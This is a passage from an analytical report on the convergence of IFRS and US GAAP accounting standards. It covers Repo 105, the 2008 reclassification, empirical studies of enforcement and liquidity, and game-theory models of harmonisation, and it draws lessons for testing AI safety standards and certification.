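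The boards agreed on how leases should appear on the balance sheet but not on how they should affect profit. Companies used to keep many leases off their balance sheets, so an airline that rented its aircraft could seem to owe far less than one that had borrowed to buy them. In early 2016, both boards issued new standards that made companies record an asset and a liability for most leases longer than a year. IFRS treats nearly every lease as if the company had borrowed to buy the use of the asset, while US GAAP keeps a separate category of "operating leases", whose cost a company generally spreads evenly over the lease term.

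Suppose a company signs a three-year lease with payments of 100,000 at the end of each year and an interest rate of 5%. It begins with a liability of about 272,000 under either standard. If the lease counts as an operating lease under US GAAP, the cost is 100,000 every year. Under IFRS the company records depreciation and interest separately, and because it owes most at the beginning, the cost is about 104,400 in the first year, 100,100 in the second and 95,500 in the third. IFRS also excludes the interest from operating profit, so operating profit is higher than under US GAAP in all three years. An analyst who knows the lease terms can adjust for these differences, so they are a smaller problem than the one the boards solved.

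### The October 2008 reclassification

European governments had used a difference between the two sets of rules during the financial crisis. When a bank held a bond for trading, IFRS required it to record any fall in the market price as a loss. The bank could not later move the bond into a category where such falls were not recorded. US GAAP permitted such a move in rare circumstances. As bond prices collapsed in the autumn of 2008, European banks and governments complained that American banks had an option that European banks lacked.

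EU finance ministers called for equal treatment on 7 October 2008, and the Commission was prepared to change the rule in European law if the IASB did not act. The IASB amended its standard on 13 October without its usual public consultation, and the EU adopted the amendment two days later. The following month, Tweedie told a British parliamentary committee that the board had acted under the threat of a much larger European carve-out. The IFRS Foundation acknowledged in 2012 that both boards had come under political pressure during the crisis.

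The amendment also let banks backdate the change to 1 July if they made it before November. Suppose a bond was worth €95 on 1 July and €80 at the end of September. A bank that kept it classified as held for trading would record a €15 loss for the quarter. If the bank backdated the bond's transfer to 1 July, it could record the bond at €95 and avoid the loss, unless there was evidence that the borrower would not pay in full. US GAAP required banks to use the market price on the day of the transfer, so European banks received a more generous option than the American one their governments had cited.

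Deutsche Bank reported a pre-tax profit of €93 million for the third quarter of 2008. Without reclassification, it would have recorded another €845 million of losses and reported a pre-tax loss of about €750 million. The bank disclosed this because the IASB required banks to publish what they would have lost under the old treatment. Some markets had almost stopped working, and forced sales may have pushed prices well below what the bonds would eventually pay. That was a serious argument for allowing reclassification, but it did not require letting banks backdate it.

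The banks' governments used one rule-maker's exception to obtain a weaker rule from another. This was not regulatory arbitrage in the usual sense, because the banks did not choose a different country or set of standards. Here, pressure to remove a difference between two standards made one of them less strict, so supporters of convergence cannot assume that it will always lead to the stricter rule.

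### Lehman's Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, by contrast, did engage in regulatory arbitrage. Like other investment banks, it borrowed through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a bank hands over bonds for cash and promises to buy them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. A repo works like a secured loan, and banks usually account for it as one, keeping the bonds on the balance sheet and recording a debt for the cash.

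In the deals it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over bonds worth at least $105 for every $100 it received. It argued that it no longer controlled the bonds under US GAAP, because the cash would not be enough to replace them, and that it could therefore treat the deals as sales. It used the cash to pay off other debts just before the end of a quarter, published a smaller balance sheet, and then borrowed again to buy the bonds back.

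To count the deal as a sale, Lehman also needed a lawyer's opinion that its creditors could not reach the bonds if it went bankrupt. Lehman could not find an American law firm that would give this opinion under American law. A London firm gave one under English law for deals made by Lehman's British subsidiary, so Lehman moved bonds from its American business to London to use that opinion. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, reported in 2010 that these deals had removed about $50 billion from Lehman's balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008. Lehman published a net leverage ratio (adjusted assets divided by equity) of 12.1, which would have been 13.9 without Repo 105.

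Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence to bring claims against senior executives and the auditor, Ernst & Young, over Lehman's failure to tell investors about the practice. He thought the accounts could be misleading even if they technically complied with US GAAP. The FASB changed its rule in 2011 so that extra collateral no longer helped a bank record a sale.

Lehman used a gap between American and English law while reporting under a single set of accounting rules. IFRS would probably have kept the bonds on Lehman's balance sheet, because Lehman had promised to buy them back at a fixed price and so still bore the risk that they would fall in value. A common accounting standard would therefore have helped only if the boards had chosen the international approach. If they had chosen the American one, which relied on legal opinions, Lehman could still have gone to London for an opinion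 under English law.

### Netting derivatives

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A large bank may have thousands of them with another bank, some in its favour and some against it. The two banks usually sign a master agreement that combines all the contracts into one net payment if either bank fails.

US GAAP lets a bank with such an agreement show only the net amount on its balance sheet. IFRS generally requires the bank to show both sides in full, unless it has a legal right to offset them at any time and intends to settle them together. Suppose a bank has contracts worth 900 in its favour and 850 against it, other assets of 1,000, and equity of 60. Under US GAAP its total assets are 1,050, or 17.5 times its equity. Under IFRS they are 1,900, or almost 32 times its equity.

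The effect can be as large for real banks. Deutsche Bank reported total assets of €2,202 billion under IFRS at the end of 2008. It estimated that American netting rules and some smaller adjustments would have reduced the figure to about €1,030 billion. A reader who compared the published totals of Deutsche Bank and an American rival could badly misjudge which was bigger or more indebted.

The net figure is closer to what the bank would lose if the other party failed, provided the courts enforce the agreement. The gross figure shows the scale of the contracts the bank has to manage while both parties are in business. In January 2011 the boards proposed a common rule close to the international one, but the FASB decided to keep its exception. The boards settled for common disclosures instead, so banks show the amounts before and after netting in the notes to their accounts. Readers who check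 the notes therefore keep some of the benefit of reconciliation for this one item.

The difference over netting, like the one over loan losses, makes banks harder for investors to compare but gives most banks little chance for arbitrage. A bank has the same contracts and faces the same danger from them under either rule. Lehman's deals, in contrast, existed largely because of the accounting result. Checking whether a deal was done for its accounting result is a useful way to tell arbitrage from a loss of comparability, but it requires evidence about motive, which in Lehman's case became public only after the bankruptcy.

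### Drift since 2014

After the revenue standard, the boards completed their projects on leases and loan losses and then worked mostly on separate agendas. Neither board abandoned the standards they had already agreed on, but new differences appeared as each responded to its own constituents.

IFRS 18, which takes effect in 2027, changes the layout of the income statement. It defines operating profit, which companies using IFRS had calculated in different ways, and requires them to explain certain profit measures of their own in the audited notes. If a company tells investors about its "adjusted profit before restructuring costs", it may have to show how that number differs from one that IFRS defines. The FASB has not copied this layout, and in 2024 it instead required American companies to break down their expenses in more detail in the notes.

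The new standard also affects foreign companies that report under both IFRS and SEC rules. Even without reconciliation, they have to work out how it fits with restrictions on unofficial profit measures, which the SEC wrote partly to stop companies from promoting flattering figures. Deloitte's *CAQ Releases IPTF Meeting Highlights* reports that an audit industry task force has discussed with SEC staff how those restrictions apply to the measures that IFRS 18 brings into the accounts.

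Crypto assets show how a gap can open when only one board acts. In 2023 the FASB required companies to record holdings such as bitcoin at market value and include the gains and losses in profit. The IASB has no dedicated standard for them, and under IFRS many companies treat them as intangible assets, much like a purchased licence. A rise in the price of bitcoin can therefore increase an American company's profit but not the profit of a company with the same holdings that reports under IFRS.

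### The SEC's warning and what followed

In 2021 the IFRS Foundation set up a second board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), to write standards for reporting on climate and other sustainability risks. Supporters argue that these risks affect a company's prospects and that investors need comparable information about them. But the Trump administration has been reversing earlier American policies on environmental and social disclosure, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, objected to the Foundation's new priorities.

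In a speech in Paris on 10 September 2025, SEC Chair Atkins urged the IFRS Foundation to put the IASB's funding ahead of what he called "specious and speculative issues". He said that without full and stable funding for the IASB, one of the premises for dropping reconciliation in 2007 "may no longer be valid", and the SEC might have to review that decision. *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support* (Romanek) reproduces the passage. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* names Shell and Rio Tinto among the companies that file IFRS accounts without reconciling them.

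Atkins objected to how the Foundation divided its money and attention. He did not claim that IFRS had become less reliable or had moved too far from US GAAP. The SEC had considered funding in 2007 but declined to make it a condition of the rule, so he was giving it more weight than the original decision had. Recognition of foreign rules can depend on the institution behind them as well as on their content, and a new chairman may judge that institution differently.

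Three months later the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, repeated the warning about funding but also supported reducing the differences between IFRS and US GAAP where this would help investors. According to the SEC (2025), foreign companies listed in the United States had a combined market value of more than $14 trillion, about 75% of it in companies using IFRS. Restoring reconciliation would affect companies worth over $10 trillion, some of which might leave the American market, so the SEC has a strong reason to press for changes at the Foundation before reopening the rule.

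The Foundation did have financial trouble. Lugo (2026), in *Outlook 2026*, reports that only about a quarter of the jurisdictions using IFRS contributed to the IASB, and that some had reduced or stopped their payments while inflation raised the IASB's costs. SEC accounting staff had warned in December of a "serious risk of fragmentation" if the problems continued. Lugo suggests that the sustainability board was drawing resources away from accounting, but the fall in contributions would have hurt the IASB even without this.

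In August 2026 the Foundation approved separate five-year funding plans for its two boards, both of which are to shrink to 10 members from 2028. The IFRS Foundation (2026) said it had secured enough money, including from philanthropies, to fund the ISSB through 2031. The IASB may draw on its reserves while the Foundation looks for lasting income from governments, businesses that benefit from the standards, and licences to use its texts. Separating the funding partly answers Atkins's concern that sustainability work would use up the IASB's money, but the IASB does not yet have the stable funding he asked for.

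Since June 2025, the SEC has been reviewing which foreign companies should qualify for its lighter rules. When it proposed simpler reporting categories in May 2026, it limited their effect on foreign companies until that review was further along, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Cleary Discusses SEC's Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026). If the SEC brought back reconciliation, a European bank listed in New York would have to calculate its loan losses under both sets of rules, and investors would again see the size of the difference.

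## What statistical studies of common accounting rules found

Supporters of IFRS expected common rules to make accounts more informative and easier to compare. Sceptics doubted that new rules would change how companies reported. Both sides relied mostly on argument and individual cases until 2005, when so many companies began switching to IFRS at the same time that researchers could measure the effects.

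Many of the studies measured liquidity, how easily and cheaply investors can trade a share. If a dealer buys a share for $9.90 and sells it for $10.10, the 20-cent gap is called the bid-ask spread, here 2% of the midpoint price. Dealers widen the spread when they fear that the people they trade with know more about the company than they do, so better accounts should narrow it. Researchers also estimated the cost of capital, the return that investors demand for holding a company's shares.

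### Comparing companies that switched with companies that did not

Spreads change every year for reasons unrelated to accounting, so a fall after 2005 would be weak evidence by itself that IFRS reduced them. Researchers therefore compared companies that switched with a control group that did not. For example, the average spread might fall from 2.00% to 1.70% among companies that adopt IFRS, and from 2.00% to 1.82% in the control group. The adopters' spreads would probably have fallen by 0.18 percentage points anyway, so the estimated effect of the switch is the remaining 0.12 points. This method assumes that spreads in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the switch. If something else affected only the companies that switched, researchers would wrongly attribute its effect to IFRS.

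Daske, Hail and colleagues (2008), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World*, applied this method to more than 3,100 companies in 26 countries that had to adopt IFRS, using data from 2001 to 2005. Their control group included companies in countries without IFRS and companies in adopting countries whose financial year ended too late for them to have switched. The spread for companies that switched fell by 0.12 percentage points relative to the control group, about 6% of its usual level before the switch. An investor who bought $10,000 of shares and resold them at once would have saved about $12. The share of days on which a stock's price did not move also fell, by one percentage point. There was no reliable change in how far trading moves the price.

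The results for the cost of capital depended on the date the researchers chose. The cost of capital rose in the year of adoption. Investors might have reacted in advance, so the researchers repeated the calculation for the year before. They found that the cost of capital had fallen by 0.26 percentage points and that companies' market value relative to their assets had risen by 7%. They thought the 7% rise was too large for accounting rules alone to explain.

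Daske and colleagues found gains only in countries that enforced the law strictly and where companies had an incentive to be open with investors. Companies that had already adopted IFRS voluntarily gained more in 2005 than companies that had to switch that year, although the early adopters' own accounting rules had hardly changed. The researchers looked for evidence that the early adopters benefited because investors could now compare them with other companies, but found none. The improvement in liquidity was considerably smaller when they tracked 6,500 companies month by month, which better separates the effect of IFRS from other changes. Many governments had strengthened enforcement at about the same time, and the researchers warned against attributing all or even most of the gains to IFRS.

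### Serious adopters and label adopters

IFRS leaves many decisions to managers. A bank, for example, decides when a loan's risk has increased "significantly". In the notes to its accounts, a company can describe its risks in specific terms or in phrases that would suit any company, so managers who want to reveal little still can. KPMG and Ernst & Young both examined companies' first IFRS accounts and concluded that the accounts kept a strong national character.

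The same four researchers returned to this problem in *Adopting a Label* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2013). They divided companies into "serious" adopters, for which IFRS was part of a wider effort to be more transparent, and "label" adopters, which changed little except the name of their accounting rules. They classified companies by changes in their incentives, reporting practices and outside scrutiny around the time of the switch. Among companies that chose IFRS voluntarily, liquidity and the cost of capital often did not change on average, but liquidity rose and the cost of capital fell for serious adopters and not for label adopters. The results were similar for companies that had to switch.

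The division helps explain why averages can mislead, but it does not show how much IFRS contributed to the serious adopters' gains. A company that plans to sell new shares may hire a better auditor, publish more information and spend more time with investors in the year it adopts IFRS. Its shares might have become easier to trade even if it had kept its old accounting rules.

Whole countries can also have good standards and poor accounts. In *Incentives versus standards*, Ball, Robin and Wu (2003) studied Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which had taken their standards from British, American and international sources that experts rated highly. The researchers judged accounts by how promptly they reflected a company's gains and losses, especially losses. If a company loses its largest customer, for example, its share price drops immediately. Prompt accounts show the damage in that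 year's profit, while slow ones spread it over several years. By this test, accounts in the four economies were no better than those in "code law" countries such as Germany and France, whose standards were less well regarded. Ball and colleagues attributed this to the incentives of managers and auditors, and concluded that ranking countries by their standards alone was misleading.

Robert Holthausen discussed the paper in the same issue of the journal, in *Testing the Relative Power of Accounting Standards Versus Incentives* (2003). He accepted that the evidence was consistent with a large role for incentives, enforcement and ownership, but questioned whether the results could be used to judge the quality of the accounts. Prompt reporting of losses is only one thing readers want from accounts, so his objection weakens the claim that East Asian accounts were poor overall more than the claim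 that standards did not determine them.

### Common rules or stricter enforcement?

The EU law that introduced IFRS also required member states to make sure companies complied, but let them decide how. Some made large changes to enforcement and others made few. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, used this difference to study whether IFRS or the changes in enforcement had improved liquidity. They asked securities regulators and PwC accounting experts when each country had substantially strengthened enforcement. They combined the answers with 613,752 quarterly observations of companies from 2001 to 2009, in up to 35 countries that adopted IFRS and 21 that served as a control group.

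Five European countries had introduced IFRS and stricter enforcement together: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Germany had never systematically checked whether listed companies followed accounting standards. A new panel started doing so in late 2005, reviewed about 130 companies in each of its first two years and found errors in about a third. British reviewers had mostly waited for complaints, but by April 2005 they were choosing accounts by risk and at random.

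Liquidity improved in these five countries, but the researchers found no reliable improvement in the rest of the EU or in non-EU countries that adopted IFRS. They could also study enforcement separately, because some countries had changed enforcement at a different time from their accounting rules, and Japan had strengthened enforcement without adopting IFRS.

| Countries | What changed | Estimated gain in liquidity |
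|---|---|---:|
| Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom | IFRS and enforcement together | 18–24%, depending on the test |
| IFRS countries that reformed enforcement at another time, such as Sweden and Hong Kong | Enforcement | 16% |
| Japan | Enforcement, without IFRS | 15% |
| Countries that adopted IFRS without reforming enforcement at the same time | IFRS | No reliable gain |

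The improvement was worth between $350,000 and $1.5 million a year in lower trading costs for the average company in the five countries, depending on which costs the researchers counted, and $110,000 to $290,000 for the median company. The researchers did not estimate what companies and governments had spent to achieve it.

Strong regulators and IFRS together probably don't explain the gain in liquidity. The five countries had both, but so did other countries, including Australia, that saw no noticeable gain. The gain also remained after the researchers allowed for new EU laws on insider trading and company disclosure, which could have distorted the result. To do this, they used the fact that companies' financial years end in different months, so some published their first IFRS accounts later than others in the same country.

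Companies that had already been using IFRS voluntarily provide another check, because in 2005 they faced the new enforcement but hardly any change in accounting rules. Their liquidity improved about as much as that of first-time adopters in the five countries that had strengthened enforcement, and did not improve elsewhere. This also explains why voluntary adopters in the 2008 study had gained from a requirement they already met. Among the five countries, the gains were generally larger where the old national rules had been closer to IFRS. One would expect the opposite if the new rules were responsible, though a comparison of only five countries is weak evidence.

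Christensen and colleagues concluded that the change of standards was unlikely to be an important cause of the gains. They were less sure that enforcement was the cause, because governments may have made other reforms at the same time, as Germany did when it tightened its audit rules in 2005. Deciding which countries had made a "substantive" change to enforcement also required some judgement. The researchers left out Denmark, which had been checking accounts before 2005 and tightened its system that year, but including it made little difference.

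### The reply and the missing companies

Two other accounting researchers replied in the same issue. They argued that the evidence, taken at face value, showed benefits from both reforms and the largest benefits where countries combined them, and that both were necessary. The estimates give some support to the claim that combining the reforms helped most, since the gain was 24% where they came together and 16% where IFRS countries reformed enforcement separately. However, the difference could be due to chance, or to some countries' enforcement reforms being much more ambitious than others'. Japan's 15% gain is hard to reconcile with the claim that both reforms were necessary. IFRS may still have helped European governments justify stricter enforcement, an effect this kind of comparison cannot detect.

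Companies could also avoid the rules by leaving regulated stock exchanges, where IFRS was generally required. Hitz, Lehmann and Kaumanns (2017), in *A missing link*, noticed that the number of listed companies had fallen in countries that adopted IFRS relative to countries that had not. They found evidence that some companies had left regulated exchanges because the costs of IFRS outweighed its benefits for them.

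These departures can raise average liquidity even if no company's shares become easier to trade. Suppose an exchange has eight companies with spreads of 1% and two small ones with spreads of 6%. The average is 2%. If both small companies leave, the average drops to 1%, though the other eight spreads haven't changed. Hitz and colleagues again found that the gains in liquidity were concentrated in countries that had strengthened enforcement, but they attributed part of the gains to companies leaving.

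Christensen and colleagues found similar results when they followed the same companies over time. This method avoids the simplest form of the problem with averages but does not remove it entirely, because companies that expected to benefit from the new system were more likely to stay. The problem is worse for a voluntary AI standard, since a developer that expects to do badly under it need never adopt it.

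### Are IFRS and American figures comparable?

Liquidity is an indirect measure of comparability. Barth, Landsman and colleagues (2010) examined the accounting figures more directly in *Are International Accounting Standards-Based and US GAAP-Based Accounting Amounts Comparable?* They tested whether the figures were related to share prices in a similar way in companies using IFRS and in American companies. If a dollar of reported profit goes with about $15 of share value in the United States but only $9 elsewhere, an investor cannot treat the two profits as equivalent.

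They found that foreign companies' figures were more comparable with American ones after the companies adopted IFRS than under their old national rules. Comparability was greater for companies that had to adopt IFRS than for those that volunteered. It was also greater in countries with strict enforcement and in more recent years, when the FASB and the IASB had agreed on more standards. Significant differences remained. These findings are the best statistical evidence in favour of common text, because comparability is what common rules are supposed to achieve, but enforcement also seems to have affected it.

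Comparisons across countries also pick up differences in regulation, as *Value relevance and market valuation of assets* (2021) points out. Looking only at companies that file with the SEC removes much of that problem. *Are International Financial Reporting Standards-Based and U.S. GAAP-Based Accounting Amounts Comparable*, an article with nearly the same title as Barth's, compared foreign companies listed in the United States and found no significant difference between IFRS and US GAAP figures in how well they explained share prices or how promptly they reflected events.

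This is only limited reassurance for an investor in a single company. Two sets of rules can be equally informative on average and still give very different results for the same business, as German and American rules did for Daimler-Benz in 1993.

### What investors lost when reconciliation ended

Studies of reconciliation seem to conflict. While the SEC still required it, researchers found that neither IFRS nor US GAAP figures were better at explaining foreign companies' share prices, but that the reconciliation gave investors useful information beyond the IFRS accounts. That suggests removing it should have left investors worse off. Yet Kim, Li and Li (2012) found no evidence that liquidity worsened or the cost of capital rose after the SEC dropped the requirement.

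Both findings could be correct. Analysts may have learned to estimate the main differences themselves, or found the same information in the notes to the accounts. The loss may also have been too small to detect, particularly because the rule changed just before the worst of the financial crisis, when share prices and trading costs moved much more for other reasons. The companies in these studies had all chosen to list in New York, where they faced SEC review and lawsuits from American investors, so the studies cannot show that reconciliation would be equally unnecessary for companies under weaker supervision.

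This evidence gives little support to the prediction that ending reconciliation would seriously harm investors. It does not test the CFA Institute's other prediction, that the two boards would lose interest in convergence, because share prices do not measure how hard standard-setters work.

### Why countries adopt and what happened after the United States did not

Many governments adopted IFRS even though it did little for liquidity on its own. Karthik Ramanna and Ewa Sletten (2014) tested one explanation, that a country gains more from adopting IFRS when the countries it trades and invests with already use it. A company's foreign lenders and investors can then read its accounts without learning another set of rules. Ramanna and Sletten found that this partly explained the spread of IFRS between 2003 and 2008. Smaller countries responded more strongly to their partners' adoption, and economic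 ties with the EU were especially important.

Their finding supports Pacter's view that Europe's decision led a growing number of other countries to follow. It also means a standard can spread because others use it, even if it is no better than its rivals. But countries that trade heavily with each other may also have similar laws and legal traditions, so the effect of trade is difficult to isolate completely.

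IFRS kept spreading without the United States. David Koo, John Jiang and Isabel Wang found that the share of companies outside North America using IFRS rose from 53.3% in 2011 to 76.7% in 2022, according to George Mason University's *Does the world need a 'universal language' of accounting?* Some experts had feared that the SEC's inaction in 2012 would discourage other countries from adopting the standards. The researchers also reviewed comparisons that KPMG and PwC had published over the years and concluded that the differences between IFRS and US GAAP had peaked before 2012.

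Koo prefers "managed divergence", in which two boards of similar quality work separately but keep learning from each other. He argues that a single global board might become the object of political conflict, and that the cost of switching may exceed the benefit when the two sets of rules are already close. The evidence on liquidity is compatible with this argument. But the adoption figures stop in 2022, before the FASB's rule on crypto assets and the IASB's new income statement. Counting the differences between two texts also doesn't measure their size, and one large difference, such as the disagreement about netting derivatives, can matter more than many small ones.

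### The limits of market evidence

More studies of the same event would not necessarily settle the dispute over enforcement. In a presentation to doctoral students, Leuz (2015), who co-wrote the enforcement study, warned that "piling up" research does not really work. His timeline of European reforms shows that between 2004 and 2008, the EU introduced IFRS and new laws on market abuse, company disclosure, share offerings, investment services and takeovers. Researchers could compare annual figures before and after 2005 in a hundred studies and mistake the effect of another law for the effect of IFRS in all of them. Slow-moving outcomes, such as the quality of reported profits, are especially hard to attribute to one reform.

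Ray Ball, who led the East Asian study, raises a more fundamental objection in *By What Criteria Do We Evaluate Accounting* (2023). He argues that accounting works together with other institutions, so it may be impossible to say how much each contributes. For example, American accountants could begin valuing many securities at market prices in 1993 partly because markets had become more active and electronic services supplied reliable prices. Without those prices, the rule would have been much less useful. On this view, the benefits of IFRS may have required both the text and enforcement, so it makes little sense to ask which one produced them. Still, a government deciding what to improve next needs to know which part is missing, and the comparison of countries provides evidence about that.

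Ball also cautions that average effects on share prices are a poor guide to whether society is better off. A narrower spread benefits people who trade shares, but it does not show whether employees, customers or taxpayers gained, or whether the benefits exceeded the cost of new systems and retraining. This limitation would be more serious for AI safety, because an unsafe system may harm people who have no commercial relationship with the company that built it. A rise in an AI company's share price after it adopts a standard would be almost no evidence that its products had become safer.

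### A finding that can be tested on AI

In the enforcement study, common accounting rules alone had no detectable effect on liquidity. Stricter checking was associated with liquidity gains of about 15%, even without common rules. Common rules did make companies' figures more comparable. If AI safety standards work the same way, a shared standard should help buyers compare developers' claims but do little to make those claims more reliable unless someone also checks them more strictly.

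The EU may provide a test. Its member states will share harmonised standards such as EN 18286, but their national authorities may differ in how actively they check AI providers, as they did with accounts in 2005. Researchers could compare changes in the rate of serious incidents, or in independent test results, between countries with active authorities and those without, but they would need to start measuring before the checks began. Providers that already met the standard would be particularly informative, because any later improvement among them would more likely come from the checking than from the standard's text.

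Researchers could make a rougher comparison sooner, between companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 by accredited bodies and those certified by unaccredited ones. If the first group's systems performed no better in independent tests, accreditation would look less valuable than its supporters believe. If they performed better, researchers would still have to rule out that more careful companies choose stricter certifiers.

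## What theory predicts and how far accounting resembles AI

Accounting is a single case, and its history alone cannot explain why the boards agreed on revenue but not on loan losses, or why convergence slowed after regulators began to accept each other's rules. Economists and political scientists have more general explanations of when separate standards merge, and a simple game models much of the problem.

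### A game between two regulators

Northland and Southland, the two countries from the earlier example, test cars' fuel use differently. Suppose each would gain 10 if both used the same test, because makers would test each car only once and buyers could compare every label. A country that gives up its own test pays 6 to replace equipment and retrain inspectors. In the table, Northland's result comes first and Southland's second.

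| | Southland keeps its test | Southland switches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Northland keeps its test | 0, 0 | 10, 4 |
| Northland switches | 4, 10 | −6, −6 |

If both switch, each ends up with the other's old test, so they have paid 6 each and their labels still differ.

Two of the four outcomes are stable, meaning that neither country could do better by changing only its own decision. In one, Southland adopts Northland's test. Southland nets 4 and would get nothing if it had kept its own test, while Northland gets 10 and would lose 6 if it switched as well. The other stable outcome is the same with the countries reversed. Both countries prefer either of these to separate tests, but the one that keeps its test gets 6 more than the other, so they disagree about which should switch.

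Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, use it as a starting point for studying product standards, but concede that a game with two players and two choices is too simple to describe real standard-setting, which involves many parties. Still, extra players weaken an agreement less here than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by breaking it, because neither Northland nor Southland wants to leave once they share a test.

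The two countries may still never adopt a common test. Suppose neither knows what the other will do, and each thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other will switch. A country then gets an average payoff of 2 whether it keeps its own test or switches, so neither has a reason to become more likely to switch. If each does switch with that probability, they keep separate tests 64% of the time, adopt a common one only 32% of the time, and swap tests the remaining 4%.

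The countries could avoid the quarrel by writing a new test together. If each paid 6 to adopt it, each would net 4, for a combined gain of 8 instead of 14. But if both already planned to replace their old tests, they would spend the 6 anyway, and the joint test would cost nothing extra. The accounting boards were in roughly this position on revenue. On loan losses, each board's constituents favoured a different new model, so whichever board gave way would still lose something.

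### Why recognition can end convergence

If switching costs 12 instead of 6, a country that switches ends up 2 worse off, so neither switches. Together, though, the two countries would still benefit from a common test, since they would gain 20 and pay 12. Northland could pay Southland 5 to switch, which would leave Northland with 5 and Southland with 3. Standard-setters rarely have money for such payments. Neither accounting board, for example, could compensate the American companies that would have paid more tax under IFRS.

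Mutual recognition avoids the cost of switching. Suppose it is worth 7 to each country, less than a common test because buyers still face two kinds of label. When switching costs 12, both countries are better off with recognition than without it. When switching costs 6 and Southland would have to switch, it gets 4 from adopting Northland's test and 7 from recognition, so it will hold out for recognition. Northland would prefer the 10 it gets from a common test, but the two countries together get 14 either way.

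Recognition also reduces what the two countries could gain from a later agreement. A common test would now add only 3 for each country, and it would cost Southland 6. Even if Northland gave Southland its own 3 as compensation, Southland would only break even, so convergence stops without anyone opposing it.

The CFA Institute feared this when the SEC proposed to drop reconciliation. But the result depends on how well recognition works. If recognition were worth only 4 to each country, a common test would add 6 for each, and Northland could pay Southland to switch and both would still be better off. Recognition that leaves buyers confused or makers with extra paperwork therefore preserves more of the pressure to converge.

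### Network effects

With more than two countries, a standard usually becomes more valuable to each country as more of the others use it. Economists call this a network effect, and the telephone is the usual example. Suppose a country gains 2 units of benefit for each trading partner already using a standard and gives up 6 to join. Joining would leave it 2 units worse off if two partners use the standard, but 2 units better off if four do. If it joined, the standard would become more attractive to the next country.

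A standard can therefore have few users for years and then spread quickly once a large group adopts it together, as the EU's members did with IFRS. Ramanna and Sletten's study of adoption found some evidence of this effect. A very large country has less reason to adopt a shared standard, because its own companies and investors already form a big network. American companies could do without IFRS more easily than companies in a small economy that needed foreign capital.

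### Harm to people outside the deal

The calculations so far include only what the two countries' regulators care about. Suppose Southland also requires a front bumper that protects pedestrians, and Northland does not. The bumper adds $50 to the cost of a car and prevents an average of $80 in injuries. If Southland recognises Northland's approvals, and makers may seek approval in either country, a maker can leave out the bumper and save $50. Few buyers will object, because the $80 in injuries falls on pedestrians.

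The result would be different for a $50 seat belt that saved the driver $80 in injuries. Buyers who understood the benefit would pay for it, and carmakers would fit it whichever rule they followed. Under recognition, firms that can choose where to seek approval will pick the laxer rule if it is cheaper to meet and buyers don't reward the stricter one, either because buyers cannot see the difference or because the harm falls on other people.

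Grossman, McCalman and Staiger (2021), in *The “New” Economics of Trade Agreements*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model of trade between two countries whose consumers have different tastes. Firms can sell one version of a product at home and another abroad, but their costs rise the more the versions differ. If a product affects only its buyer, unregulated firms choose the best designs. Governments interfere by setting burdensome standards for imports, hoping to attract more firms to their own country. Mutual recognition solves this problem if each government can offer several standards, including one suited to its exporters.

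Mutual recognition is no longer enough once a product also affects people who did not buy it, even if all the harm stays in the buyer's country. The two governments then have to agree on the details of each other's rules. In Grossman and colleagues' model, the best rules are more lenient for imports rather than identical for all, because foreign firms pay more to adapt their products. That result may not apply to AI, because the model assumes shipping costs that make firms sell mostly at home, and a developer that serves an AI system over the internet has almost none. Even without shipping costs, the problem of harm to others would remain.

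Some of the people harmed may live in a country outside the agreement. If products sold under recognition did 16 of damage in a third country, Northland and Southland would each still gain 7, but the three countries together would lose 2.

### Whose standard wins

The game has two stable outcomes and does not predict which is more likely. Büthe and Mattli sought an explanation in how each country organises its own standard-setting. They surveyed more than two thousand firms and conducted over two hundred interviews about the IASB, ISO and the IEC, and summarised the results in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011). In all three bodies, influence went to those who learned of a new project early and spoke with a single voice. In finance, American institutions helped companies do this and European ones did not, so American interests tended to prevail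 at the IASB. The reverse was true for manufactured products, and European interests tended to prevail at ISO and the IEC. Governments played little part.

On this account, Europeans should do well in SC 42, which belongs to ISO and the IEC. But Büthe and Mattli studied fields where one body had little competition, and winning the argument inside such a body does not guarantee that everyone will use the resulting standard. American influence at the IASB did not lead the United States to adopt IFRS. The European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 a poor fit for the AI Act, even though Europeans had a strong position in the organisations that wrote it. In a note to their earlier article, Mattli and Büthe also mention that powerful players dissatisfied with an institution may set up a rival one, a possibility they associate with the realist school of international relations.

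Beth Simmons, a political scientist, gives more weight to market size. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons 2001) examines financial regulation at a time when American stock markets made up nearly half the value of the world's shares. She assumes that regulators in such a dominant market choose rules to suit themselves and that other countries then react. The outcome depends on whether other countries gain by copying the rule and how much they harm the dominant market if they refuse. Her four cases cover the possible combinations.

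| Subject | Do others gain by copying? | Does refusal harm the dominant market? | What Simmons expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Yes, because banks under weak rules look risky | Yes, because one bank's failure can spread | Markets push countries to converge, and an international body offers technical help |
| Money laundering | No, because strict banks lose business | Yes, because criminals use the laxest countries | Countries converge only under political pressure, through a body that inspects and punishes |
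| Accounting for listed companies | Yes, because companies want access to American investors | Very little | Markets push countries to converge, without a strong international body |
| Sharing information about securities fraud | No | Little | Little convergence |

Bank capital rules spread as she would expect. American and British regulators agreed on an approach, and central bankers from the G-10 group of leading economies adopted a version of it in 1987. Many countries outside the group copied it because their banks would otherwise have looked inferior. To combat money laundering, the United States first threatened to cut foreign banks off from its payment system, but this had little effect. In 1989 it and other rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force, whose members inspect each other's laws and publicly name countries that fall short.

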